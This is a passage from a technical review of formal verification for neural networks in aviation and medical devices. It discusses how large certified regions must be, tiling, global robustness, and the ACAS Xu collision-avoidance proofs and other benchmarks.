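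In larger networks, the margin for rounding error can prevent more inputs from being certified. When Murray widened the layers of the particle-physics network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the share of certificates lost to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Measuring the errors in advance recovered most of the lost certificates, but a large camera network adds up many more values, so its developer may have to choose between a real-number proof that ignores the product's arithmetic and a proof that accounts for it but certifies far fewer inputs.

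## How large a certified region must be

No aviation or medical rule sets a minimum size for a certified region. EASA leaves the applicant to choose acceptable stability levels under LM-02, and the FDA's draft guidance names no radius. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that neither the EU AI Act nor the main US and international frameworks for AI in general specify a numerical level of acceptable risk. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure does not convert directly into a radius.

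The applicant therefore has to argue that its regions are large enough, and can do so in five main ways. In the table, r is the radius, e is the largest disturbance expected in service, X is the ODD written as a set of inputs, and R is the union of the certified regions.

| Argument | What the applicant shows | It also assumes | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disturbance | r ≥ e | The sensor's specification is correct | Untested inputs behave like tested ones |
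| Tiling | X ⊆ B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_N, with a proof for every box | The verifier can settle every box | X contains every input that occurs in service |
| Share of volume | vol(R ∩ X) / vol(X) ≥ v | Overlaps count only once | Equal volumes matter equally |
| Share of probability | P(x ∈ R) ≥ 1 − β | Something else deals with the remaining inputs | The developer knows how often each input occurs |
| Sampling | With confidence 1 − α, at least a share s of inputs would pass the local check | The draws are independent | The sample resembles service |

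### A radius larger than the disturbance

Suppose an altimeter reads from 0 to 10,000 metres with an error of at most 50 metres, and the network receives the altitude scaled to [0, 1]. The scaled error is then at most 50/10,000, or 0.005, so the region has to extend at least that far in the altitude direction. Other errors add to this. If the aircraft climbs at 15 metres a second and the reading is half a second old, the total error can reach 57.5 metres and the radius has to be at least 0.00575.

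Many specifications give a standard deviation for the error but no hard limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a region of three standard deviations covers a single reading 99.73% of the time. Five independent inputs all stay inside the region 98.7% of the time, but 216 do so only 56% of the time.

An Airbus network with 216 inputs predicts the stress on aircraft parts from the loads on the structure. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) let each input vary by 5% of its value, a figure based partly on safety requirements from structural experts. The radius therefore has an engineering basis, but an input whose scaled value is zero is not varied. They checked 1,000 test points and acknowledge that this does not prove robustness over a continuous domain.

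For images, the result also depends on how the developer measures distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise equal to 1% of the brightness range in each value has a Euclidean size of about 0.01 × √150,000, or 3.9. That is about six times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example of randomised smoothing, so a certificate with a radius that seems large may not cover ordinary camera noise.

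Even a large enough radius covers only sensor errors around the inputs the developer tested. If the test flights were at 3,000 and 4,000 metres, regions that extend 57.5 metres from each do not cover 3,500 metres.

### Cutting the domain into boxes

To cover the whole ODD, the developer can cut it into boxes and prove the property in each one. With every input scaled to [0, 1] and a radius of 0.05, a box has a side of 0.1, so each input needs ten intervals. For d inputs, the number of boxes is

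N = (1 / 2r)^d.

A network with five inputs needs 10⁵ boxes, and one with 20 inputs needs 10²⁰. At a millisecond per box, checking them all takes 100 seconds for the five-input network and about three billion years for the 20-input network. Halving the radius multiplies the number of boxes by 32 for five inputs and by about a million for 20.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses 198,764 boxes to tile the possible starting positions and directions in an encounter between two aircraft, with both initial speeds fixed. If the speeds also varied, with ten intervals each, the same method would need almost 20 million boxes.

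The boxes can differ in size. A verifier can start with large ones and split only those in which the proof fails, as in branch and bound. The calculation above is therefore a guide for networks that need small boxes everywhere, not a minimum for all networks.

Tiling works directly for a property such as "the pump never exceeds its maximum rate", because each input only has to lie in some box where the property holds. Stability is harder to guarantee, because an input on the edge of a box could get a different label after a tiny step into the next one, even if the verifier proves that the label stays the same within each box. To guarantee a radius of 0.05 around every input, the developer has to extend each box by 0.05 on every side before running the verifier. The number of boxes stays the same, but each now has a side of 0.2, which makes the proof harder.

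The boxes also must not leave gaps. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses Dafny, a language for machine-checked programs, to prove that the verifier VeRAPAk splits a region into smaller boxes that stay inside it and do not overlap. Two boxes do not overlap if, for at least one input variable, one box ends before or where the other begins. These two properties don't rule out gaps, but they mean that if the volumes of the smaller boxes add up exactly to the volume of the original region, there are no gaps.

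Real domains are rarely box-shaped. An ODD that allows altitudes up to 12,000 metres and temperatures up to 40 °C, if treated as a box, includes 40 °C at 12,000 metres, which never occurs. The network may fail there, but that failure would have no practical effect. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes how Collins Aerospace approximates the ODD by a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. Existing verifiers can work with such shapes directly. But if the points come from recorded flights, the hull leaves out any condition more extreme than those recorded, so an expert still has to check its edges.

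### Proving a bound on the error

A stable network can still be wrong, but when the correct output is a known function of a few inputs, tiling can also bound the network's error. This bound is a formal alternative to the statistical generalisation bounds that EASA asks for under LM-04.

Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes how Collins Aerospace does this for networks with few inputs and a well-defined, bounded input space:

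1. The developer divides the input space into regions.
2. For each region, a verifier tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point.
3. Where the proof fails, the developer samples or generates more data and divides the region further.

Collins Aerospace used the method to verify a network that performs an avionics function. The resulting bound holds for every input in the proved regions and has no confidence level, unlike a statistical bound on the average error.

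To bound the error between data points, the verifier needs to know something about the correct answer there. One possible assumption is a limit K on how quickly the correct function g can change. In a box of radius r around a data point c, the correct answer then stays within Kr of g(c). It is therefore enough to prove that

|f(x) − g(c)| ≤ t − Kr for every x in the box,

because the error |f(x) − g(x)| is then at most t. Suppose the permitted error t is 50 metres, K is 400 metres per unit and r is 0.05. The correct answer can move by 20 metres within the box, so the network has to stay within 30 metres of g(c). If K were 1,000, the correct answer could move by the full 50 metres, which would leave no allowance for the network. The developer would need smaller boxes and more data points.

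When g is a formula, the verifier can use a better method. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces the formula in each box with a linear approximation and adds a bound on its error. Smaller boxes make the approximation more accurate, and the result remains sound.

The weakest premise is that the developer knows g, or at least K. This is reasonable for a network that imitates a table or an equation, but nobody has a formula for the correct answer halfway between two photographs of a runway. Developers of camera networks have to rely on statistics instead. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) warns that some measures used in generalisation bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose between networks by such a measure could pick the worse one.

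### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

A network F is *locally robust* at an input x₀ if

F(x) = F(x₀) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r.

The obvious *global* version would require this at every x₀ in the domain. But no classifier that gives two different answers can meet that requirement if the domain is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two inputs. The proof is short:

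1. Take an input a that the network labels "runway" and an input b that it labels "no runway", and follow a path from a to b.
2. Let c be the point where the unbroken run of "runway" answers ends.
3. However close one looks to c, there are inputs on the path with the label "runway" and inputs with another label.
4. No positive radius can therefore work at c, so its radius is zero.

For any fixed radius, the requirement fails in a band around the decision boundary. If a classifier with one input in [0, 1] changes its answer at 0.5 and the radius is 0.05, the requirement fails between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10% of the domain. Better training cannot remove the band, because even a perfect runway detector must change its answer at some point as the aircraft turns and the runway leaves view.

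EASA's LM-12, which calls for stability over the whole ODD, therefore can't mean that the label never changes after a small disturbance. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that a tiny radius may be acceptable near a decision boundary. But *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still finds no settled definition of global robustness, so an applicant who uses the term has to state which definition they mean.

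One solution is to let the network abstain near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a label ⊥ for "no reliable prediction" and requires that, for any two inputs at most r apart,

F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

In the example with one input, the network could abstain on inputs from 0.475 to 0.525. Any "runway" input would then be more than 0.05 from any "no runway" input, and the network would abstain on only 5% of the domain. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a study of classifiers built from decision trees, shows how to do this without retraining. The developer identifies a set of inputs where the classifier is stable, then wraps the classifier in a rule that returns the classifier's answer inside that set and ⊥ everywhere else.

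A classifier that always abstains meets the requirement, so the applicant also has to limit how often it abstains. Someone must also decide what happens when it does. A medical device can refer the scan to a doctor, but an aircraft about to land needs another source of guidance immediately.

The developer can also define the excluded margin by the network's confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the lowest confidence above which no permitted disturbance can change the answer. Their verifier computes lower and upper limits on this value. With three hours per problem, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier. A user could treat every answer with confidence above the upper limit as stable, even for untested inputs.

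Networks with a numerical output avoid the problem because they have no labels to switch between. If the requirement is only that small disturbances move the output by at most t, a continuous network can satisfy it everywhere. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a method for proving such bounds by comparing two runs of the network.

The limit t still needs a justification. For the Airbus stress network, Ducoffe and colleagues allow the output to change by 5%, or by 1 unit if the predicted value is 10 or less. The allowance therefore drops from 1 to 0.5 as the prediction passes 10, for no obvious physical reason.

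A limit on how much a classifier's scores can change does not guarantee that its label stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives "runway" a score of 0.51 and "no runway" a score of 0.49. If the first score falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02, the label changes, even though both changes are within a limit of 0.05. The same can happen when a separate program turns a network's distance estimate into a warning, because a small change in the estimate can cross the program's warning threshold.

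### Volume and probability can disagree

If the certified regions cannot tile the whole domain, the applicant can report what share of it they cover. With five inputs, 10,000 non-overlapping boxes of side 0.1 cover 10% of the volume. With 20 inputs, the same number of boxes covers one part in 10¹⁶.

The volume of a certified region has no fixed connection with safety, and it depends on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose a network works at distances from 10 to 10,000 metres, and a proof covers 1,000 to 10,000 metres. The proof covers 90% of the range in metres, but only a third of it if the network receives the logarithm of the distance. In both cases the proof omits the short distances, where a collision is closest, and a reader could not tell this from either percentage.

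The share of probability, P(x ∈ R), does not change with the units, and it can differ greatly from the share of volume. Suppose that 99% of the time in service, all the inputs lie in the middle half of their ranges. With five inputs, this central box occupies 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the domain's volume. A developer who certifies everything except the box therefore covers about 97% of the volume but only 1% of the operation. With 20 inputs, the box would occupy less than a millionth of the volume.

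Probability is the better measure, but to use it the applicant has to know the distribution of inputs. According to Werner, an ODD for a learned component should contain the distributions of its parameters as well as their ranges. Developers can estimate the distributions fairly well for common conditions. The estimates are worst for rare conditions, which are likely to include emergencies. A region with 99% of the probability could leave out every engine failure, so the applicant would still need an argument about the remaining 1%.

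Airbus researchers have used a definition of safety with the same weakness. In a presentation, Ducoffe (2022) calls a network (1 − ε)-safe if it over-estimates a reference function with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a given distribution. This suits a quantity such as braking distance, where an over-estimate is usually the safer mistake. The developer can make the network safer by adding a fixed amount to its estimates. But if wet runways are more common in service than in the assumed distribution, the true probability of an under-estimate could exceed ε.

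Certified regions with a known probability could also strengthen test results. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, derive a generalisation bound for a network that makes no errors in a verified region. If P is the probability of that region, m is the number of test examples and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, their formula for the gap between the true and measured error is approximately

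√[ln(1/δ) / (2m(1 + P))].

With 1,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is 4.8 percentage points without a verified region and 3.5 points with a verified region that holds 90% of the probability. Testing alone would need about 900 more examples to achieve the same reduction. A region that held all the probability would reduce the gap only to 3.4 points, even though the network could then make no errors. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge that their formula is not optimal in that case.

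A simpler calculation makes better use of the proof. If the network makes no errors inside the region, its overall error is

E = (1 − P) × E_outside.

The developer can therefore run all 1,000 tests on inputs outside the region. These tests bound E_outside at 4.8 points above the measured rate, and multiplying that gap by 0.1 gives a gap of about half a point in the overall error.

Both calculations need proofs that the answers are correct throughout the region, not only that they stay the same. They also need a value for P, which Walker and Lomuscio assume to be known. The developer can estimate P by collecting new inputs and measuring what share fall inside the certified regions. For a network with few input variables, the share may be large. For a camera network, it will probably be zero and the proofs will hardly improve the bound, because a photograph from a new flight almost never matches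 an old one to within a few brightness levels in every pixel.

### Extending local results from a sample

Sampling avoids this difficulty because new inputs do not have to fall inside the old regions. The developer draws inputs at random from service, runs a sound verifier on the region around each one, and estimates how often a new input would pass the same check. If all 300 of 300 sampled inputs pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all inputs would pass. The calculation for the tumour scans combined proofs and statistics in this way.

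Sound verifiers struggle with large networks, so some researchers sample the disturbances as well. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, present a tool of this kind, which they hope will help to certify networks for aerospace. For one category of image, such as aeroplanes, it works as follows:

1. The tool draws a number of images from the category and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
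2. Around each image, it tries random disturbances up to a fixed size and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability that a disturbance would cause a failure.
4. It averages the results over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the statistical error.

In a test of a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 images from each category, aeroplanes had the highest robustness score, 99.91%, and cats and ships had the lowest, 99.52%. The test took less than 21 minutes per category.

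These scores don't support strong conclusions. The permitted error was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst categories. All the aeroplane images showed one type of airliner, the Airbus A320-200, so the comparison with other categories was uneven. Testing random disturbances can also miss a harmful one.

The confidence figures also depend on a generous assumption about how widely results can vary. If results can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the chance of the average of 100 images being more than 5 points too high is at most 61%. Levy and colleagues report at most 0.16% because they assume a much narrower range, calculated from the spread of the observed results. If one image in 500 were very fragile, a sample of 100 would miss all such images 82% of the time, and the observed spread would not reflect them.

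Levy and Perl propose using gRoMA to certify AI systems against a failure probability that an authority sets in advance. In support, they cite a comparison with exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons. The sampled estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Accuracy to within 1% is useful for comparing networks, but Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is ten million times smaller. They suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples for that precision with 99% confidence. At a million samples a second, this would take more than 70,000 years.

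The fitted normal distribution needs far fewer samples, but only because it extrapolates from common scores to extremely rare ones. A statistical test on a few thousand scores can't show that the distribution is still normal for scores as rare as one in a billion. Levy and Perl recognise that their guarantee fails if the scores are not normal. One of their remedies is to choose a nearby set of disturbances for which the scores are normal. An approver should be wary of this remedy, because conditions in service should determine the disturbances.

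### Fog, glare and a different scanner

Most image proofs cover only small pixel changes, which do not represent fog, glare or a new scanner. Galibert and colleagues distinguish disturbances at the level of pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios, and these proofs cover only the lowest level, pixels.

A larger radius does not help, because a region large enough to include the night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026, *Testing Between the Test Cases*). The property would probably be false somewhere in such a region, but the counterexample might never occur.

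The objection is right about pixel changes, but a proof can range over something else. Ghalan and colleagues studied small networks that steer a car by camera in a simulator. At each position on the road, they rendered a clear image and a second image with fog, night or low sun. They then let one number s control the strength of the disturbance:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

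The verifier had to cover one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and bounded how far the disturbance could move the steering. They then averaged these bounds along the route and compared the average with the steering error that would take the car out of its lane.

On one road, a network trained only in clear weather had a calculated steering error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. With low sun, the error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A developer who checked only the full-strength images would have approved the network in both conditions.

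In the simulator, the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues see this as support for their method. But they drove the laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so a problem at intermediate strength does not explain the failures. The averaged steering error may therefore be an unreliable measure of whether the car stays in its lane, even though the bounds on it are sound.

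Another network, trained in all the conditions, stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed the formal check. The verifier let the strength vary from one position to the next, and some combinations pushed the average about 20% over the limit. The simulator can't vary the strength this way, but real fog is often patchy, so an approver should take the result seriously.

The blended images are also only approximate. In a simple physical model, fog hides a share 1 − e^(−kd) of the contrast of an object at distance d. With k = 0.01 per metre, it hides 39% at 50 metres and 86% at 200 metres. Fog half as dense hides 22% and 63%, whereas a half-strength blend hides 20% and 43%. The half-strength blend makes distant markings too easy to see, and no single value of s is right for both distances.

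Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well. They abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A developer therefore has to compare the network's responses as well as the images before relying on artificial disturbances, including those generated by a physical formula.

For landing, a proof can cover a range of aircraft positions. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) combines the controller with a geometric model of the camera, so that the aircraft's position and direction determine the image. It then divides the ranges of these few quantities into boxes, far fewer than the pixels would need. The proof covers views from positions that nobody photographed, but only if the camera model is accurate. Covering worn paint or a shadow across the runway would require additional variables.

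Some variations have no convenient formula, and for these Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests using a *generative model*. This is a second network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The verifier can treat the two networks as one and try to prove that

f(G(z)) ∈ Y for every z ∈ Z.

The weakest premise is that G can produce every image that matters. If G's training images contained no runways with snow at the edges, G may never generate one, and the proof would not cover such runways. In DO-333's terms, the formal statement would no longer be conservative.

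Differences between medical scanners are harder to handle. To use the blending method, a maker would need scans of the same patient in the same position on both machines. Ghalan and colleagues similarly rejected a collection of real road images because the clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather. A maker could instead scan an artificial body on both machines, or train a generative model on scans from each. It would then need a clinical study with both scanners to show that the artificial differences match those in real patients.

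## Proofs attempted on aviation and medical networks

Researchers have worked longest on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, it issues one of five turning advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original table of advisories takes up more than 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes as too much for older avionics. The networks that imitate the table need about 3 MB.

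### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

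Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017 and tried to prove them with Reluplex. The results were mixed, though later accounts sometimes describe all ten as proved.

| | Situation | What the network should do | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
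| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | Never give "clear of conflict" the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, flying towards the drone | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved |
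| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Advise "clear of conflict" | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated |
| 9 | Near intruder after "weak right" | Advise "strong left" | Proved |
| 10 | Distant intruder | Advise "clear of conflict" | Proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Reluplex took about four and a half days in total to complete the 41 proofs of property 1, and 50 hours to prove property 6.

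The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT took between one and about two seconds on each of the first ten queries.

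Some tools did worse. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, settled about half of the queries. ACT received three penalties for incorrect results, nnenum received one, and Agate, which its developer calls an early implementation, received 46. An approver therefore can't assume that every verifier is adequate for ACAS Xu.

The many counterexamples to property 2 concern intruders at least 17 kilometres away that are much slower than the drone. A network that gives "clear of conflict" the worst score in these cases will advise the drone to turn unnecessarily. This is less alarming than a collision, but it is a nuisance and can cause other problems.

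The proofs also cover less than a reader might expect from their number. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft near their top speeds. These conditions make up about one part in 40 million of the input space by volume. The proof is still important because they are among the most dangerous conditions in that space, but it does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away. Property 7, by contrast, covers the full input range of its network. Reluplex ran out of time on it, but three tools can now settle it in under two minutes.

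Researchers have also looked for safe regions without writing a property for each situation. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes 177 regions verified with Reluplex. The network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 of them, while the proofs for the other 52 rule out only particular wrong advisories. When designers analyse the rest of the aircraft, they can use each region's guarantee, such as "if the encounter lies here, the network will not advise a left turn".

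A new set of competition queries in 2026 tested whether ACAS Xu networks are *monotonic*, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries. This is not necessarily a safety problem, because the networks were trained to imitate a table. If the table's scores both rise and fall as distance grows, an accurate network's scores should too.

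A more useful requirement would be that the networks agree with the table. Slides from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that EASA commissioned, include the requirement that any implementation of ACAS Xu behave similarly to the reference design over the full ranges of the table (EASA, 2024). The ten properties test only parts of that requirement. An approver could accept the 139 proofs as evidence for 139 statements, but would need a separate argument that those statements together show that the system is safe.

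### Do the proved properties prevent collisions?

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision results from a sequence of them, because each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the network runs again a second later. Even if every advisory looks reasonable, the network could alternate between left and right until the two aircraft meet. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the *closed loop*, meaning the network together with the movement of both aircraft.

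*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this for two notional systems modelled on the ACAS X family, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. The method works forwards in time:

1. Divide the possible positions and speeds into small cells.
2. Use a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell.
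3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach by the next time step if it follows one of those advisories.
4. Repeat, and check whether any reachable cell contains a collision.

The method is sound because steps 2 and 3 include everything that could happen, and possibly some things that could not. It verified both systems as safe. The result depends on limits for how the aircraft can accelerate and turn, and the researchers found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. An approver would therefore have to check the limits against real aircraft and pilots as carefully as they check the proof.

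Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 networks themselves by working backwards from collisions. They first rounded the network's inputs to a grid. All positions that round to the same grid point then get the same advisory, so they could run the network once at each point and didn't need a verifier. They then calculated which earlier positions could lead to a collision. If that search reached a legitimate starting position, they made the grid finer and searched again, until they either had a proof or found an encounter in which the original network, without rounding, also caused a collision.

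They found such collisions even though their assumptions favoured the system. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory instantly and flew ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flew straight. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, since real sensors are worse, but they make a counterexample more convincing because the manufacturer can't blame the collision on a noisy sensor or a slow response.

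The 139 network-level proofs remain correct, but they do not establish collision avoidance. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that nobody had proved the system safe for every starting position. Bak and Tran's later result rules out any correct proof of that kind for the early prototype. An approver who is offered properties of individual outputs should ask for the argument that connects them to the aircraft's behaviour.

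For small controllers, researchers can put the whole loop into a single verification query. One competition benchmark concerns a controller for a *quadrotor*, a drone with four propellers, that moves in two dimensions. The model has 275 parameters and six inputs. A second network approximates the drone's movement, and a function V measures how far the drone is from its target state. The property is, in essence, that V always decreases:

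V(next state) < V(current state).

If this holds throughout a region that the drone cannot leave, the drone settles towards its target. The 80 queries cover rings of states between two values of V. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of them and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. These proofs come close to what an approver wants to know, but they apply to the approximated drone, so the manufacturer would still have to bound the difference between the second network and the real aircraft.

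Open-loop checks can still find serious mistakes with little effort. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins Aerospace used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing network that plans avoidance manoeuvres. When both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns the aircraft away from the intruder, as intended. But Marabou also found a case in which an intruder approaches at the minimum distance and the aircraft does not turn away. An approver can tell from this case, without a closed-loop study, that a new network or an independent safeguard is needed.

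### The remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace worked with EASA on a less critical network. The network estimates the *remaining useful life* of a mechanical bearing from a series of sensor readings, so that maintenance staff can replace the part when necessary rather than on a fixed schedule. According to EASA, staff use the estimate on the ground. The joint project, ForMuLA, finished in April 2023, and Collins Aerospace turned the networks into a competition benchmark.

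There are three networks with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Collins Aerospace wrote three kinds of property for them:

- *Robustness*: the estimate stays close to its original value when some readings change. The changes range from 5% to 40%, and affect between 2 and 16 inputs.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger vibration should not lengthen the estimated life.
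- *If-then*: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, and a script generates them around randomly chosen test points. The if-then properties are not tied to a data point, so they look most like ordinary engineering requirements.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17. Although the allowed change is 40%, the largest robustness region lets only 16 inputs vary. In a network with 400 inputs, the other 384 keep their recorded values. None of these regions covers a loose sensor that disturbs every reading by 1%. An approver would want to know which readings can go wrong together, and whether the 16 varied inputs correspond to one faulty sensor or were chosen to make verification easier.

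The refuted queries may be more useful in practice. If a bearing's vibration gets worse and its estimated life rises from 400 to 430 hours, an engineer can see that the network is wrong without knowing the bearing's true life. Few image networks have properties like this. A search for counterexamples would have been enough to find these mistakes, since SobolBox, which only samples the network, found all 17. The verifier CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the violations.

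The bearing example is encouraging partly because little depends on the estimate. Ground crews can check it by inspecting the bearing, but a pilot making a decision in flight usually cannot wait for a comparable check.

### Craters, dents and taxiways

MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 and continued ForMuLA's evaluation of formal methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out for EASA, but it does not represent EASA's official position. Its clearest numbers for image networks come from a classifier that identifies with more than 95% accuracy whether a greyscale image of a comet or other body in space shows a crater.

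The team asked whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel can change by a fixed number of brightness levels. They used two methods that enclose the network's possible values in geometric shapes. One uses *zonotopes*, which have to be symmetrical, and the other uses *polytopes*, which can have any flat faces and fit more tightly.

| Allowed change in every pixel | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with polytopes |
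|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1,129 of 1,312 images (86%) | 1,212 of 1,312 images (92%) |
| 2 levels | 72 of 1,312 images (5%) | 157 of 1,312 images (12%) |

The share of proved images drops sharply from one level to two. The team asked whether this came from a limitation of the method or a true weakness of the network. The table isn't enough to tell, because both methods are incomplete and an image without a proof may still be stable. At two levels, the tighter shapes more than doubled the number of proofs, so loose bounds explain at least some of the failures. The team listed a search for nearby counterexamples as future work. Until someone does it, an approver knows that 157 images are stable at two levels but doesn't know whether any of the other 1,155 are.

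A change of two brightness levels out of 255 is less than 1% of the range, and a person would not notice it. Flares and radiation, the conditions that matter in space, change an image far more. The team had to model each of these disturbances mathematically before it could use formal methods.

A second example was a detector that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. It draws a box around each suspected dent and scores how likely the box is to contain an object. For one photograph, the formal analysis showed that under small disturbances the best box's score stayed between 0.9296 and 0.9297, while a weaker box's score could lie anywhere from 0.4477 to 0.4616. If the detector reported only boxes scoring above 0.45, the analysis could not rule out that such a disturbance would make the weaker box disappear.

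The team then tested the detector, without proofs, on images with blur and changed brightness, and its performance on one class of dents dropped sharply. A score that is stable to four decimal places under tiny disturbances evidently does not show that a network can handle a blurred photograph. Blur from an inspector's unsteady hand is a more likely problem than a change of one brightness level, so the test results deserve more weight here than the proofs.

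Galibert and colleagues concluded in the project's final report that most verifiable stability and robustness properties are local, although some global verification is possible for networks with few enough inputs. They also found that most formal tools were still academic, with a few industrial ones emerging, and recommended combining formal, statistical and empirical methods. Numalis sells a formal analysis tool, so the project team had no obvious reason to understate what such tools can do.

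The project's slides are more optimistic about LM-12, the stability objective. They assign it a low risk of being difficult to implement, given the right ODD. That is believable for ACAS Xu. For images, the crater results suggest that the risk is low only if one accepts test cases as evidence or chooses very small disturbances.

Results on larger image networks show that progress is uneven. One Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, about as many values as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools refuted all six of its queries, which gives an approver six faults and no assurance. A tool can refute queries at almost any scale because it needs to find only one bad input and run the network on it.

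Proof attempts have produced better results on another benchmark, in which a controller uses camera images to keep an aircraft moving along a taxiway. The results are better because researchers replaced the pixel inputs with four numbers, from which a generative model creates the camera image. The numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle at which it is pointing, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only those four inputs.

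The property compares the network's output y with a simple linear formula, which has a matrix A, a constant b and a permitted error from −u to +v:

Ax + b − u ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + v for every x in the region.

Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs establish that the formula is an accurate substitute for the network, but not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. An engineer could use the formula in a closed-loop analysis because it is far easier to handle there than the network. The proofs would then be one step in a longer argument that also depends on whether the generated images resemble real ones.

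Proofs about camera movement that don't use a generative model have covered only tiny movements. A benchmark of indoor scenes tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves or rotates slightly, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 queries. The permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on approach at 70 metres a second covers that distance in about a seventh of a microsecond, so a landing system could not rely on proofs that cover such small movements.

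Proofs for runway systems are at an earlier stage. NNLander-VeriF presents a geometric camera model for landing, but Paul and colleagues reported no proof about their runway network.

### Heartbeats, medical questions and insulin

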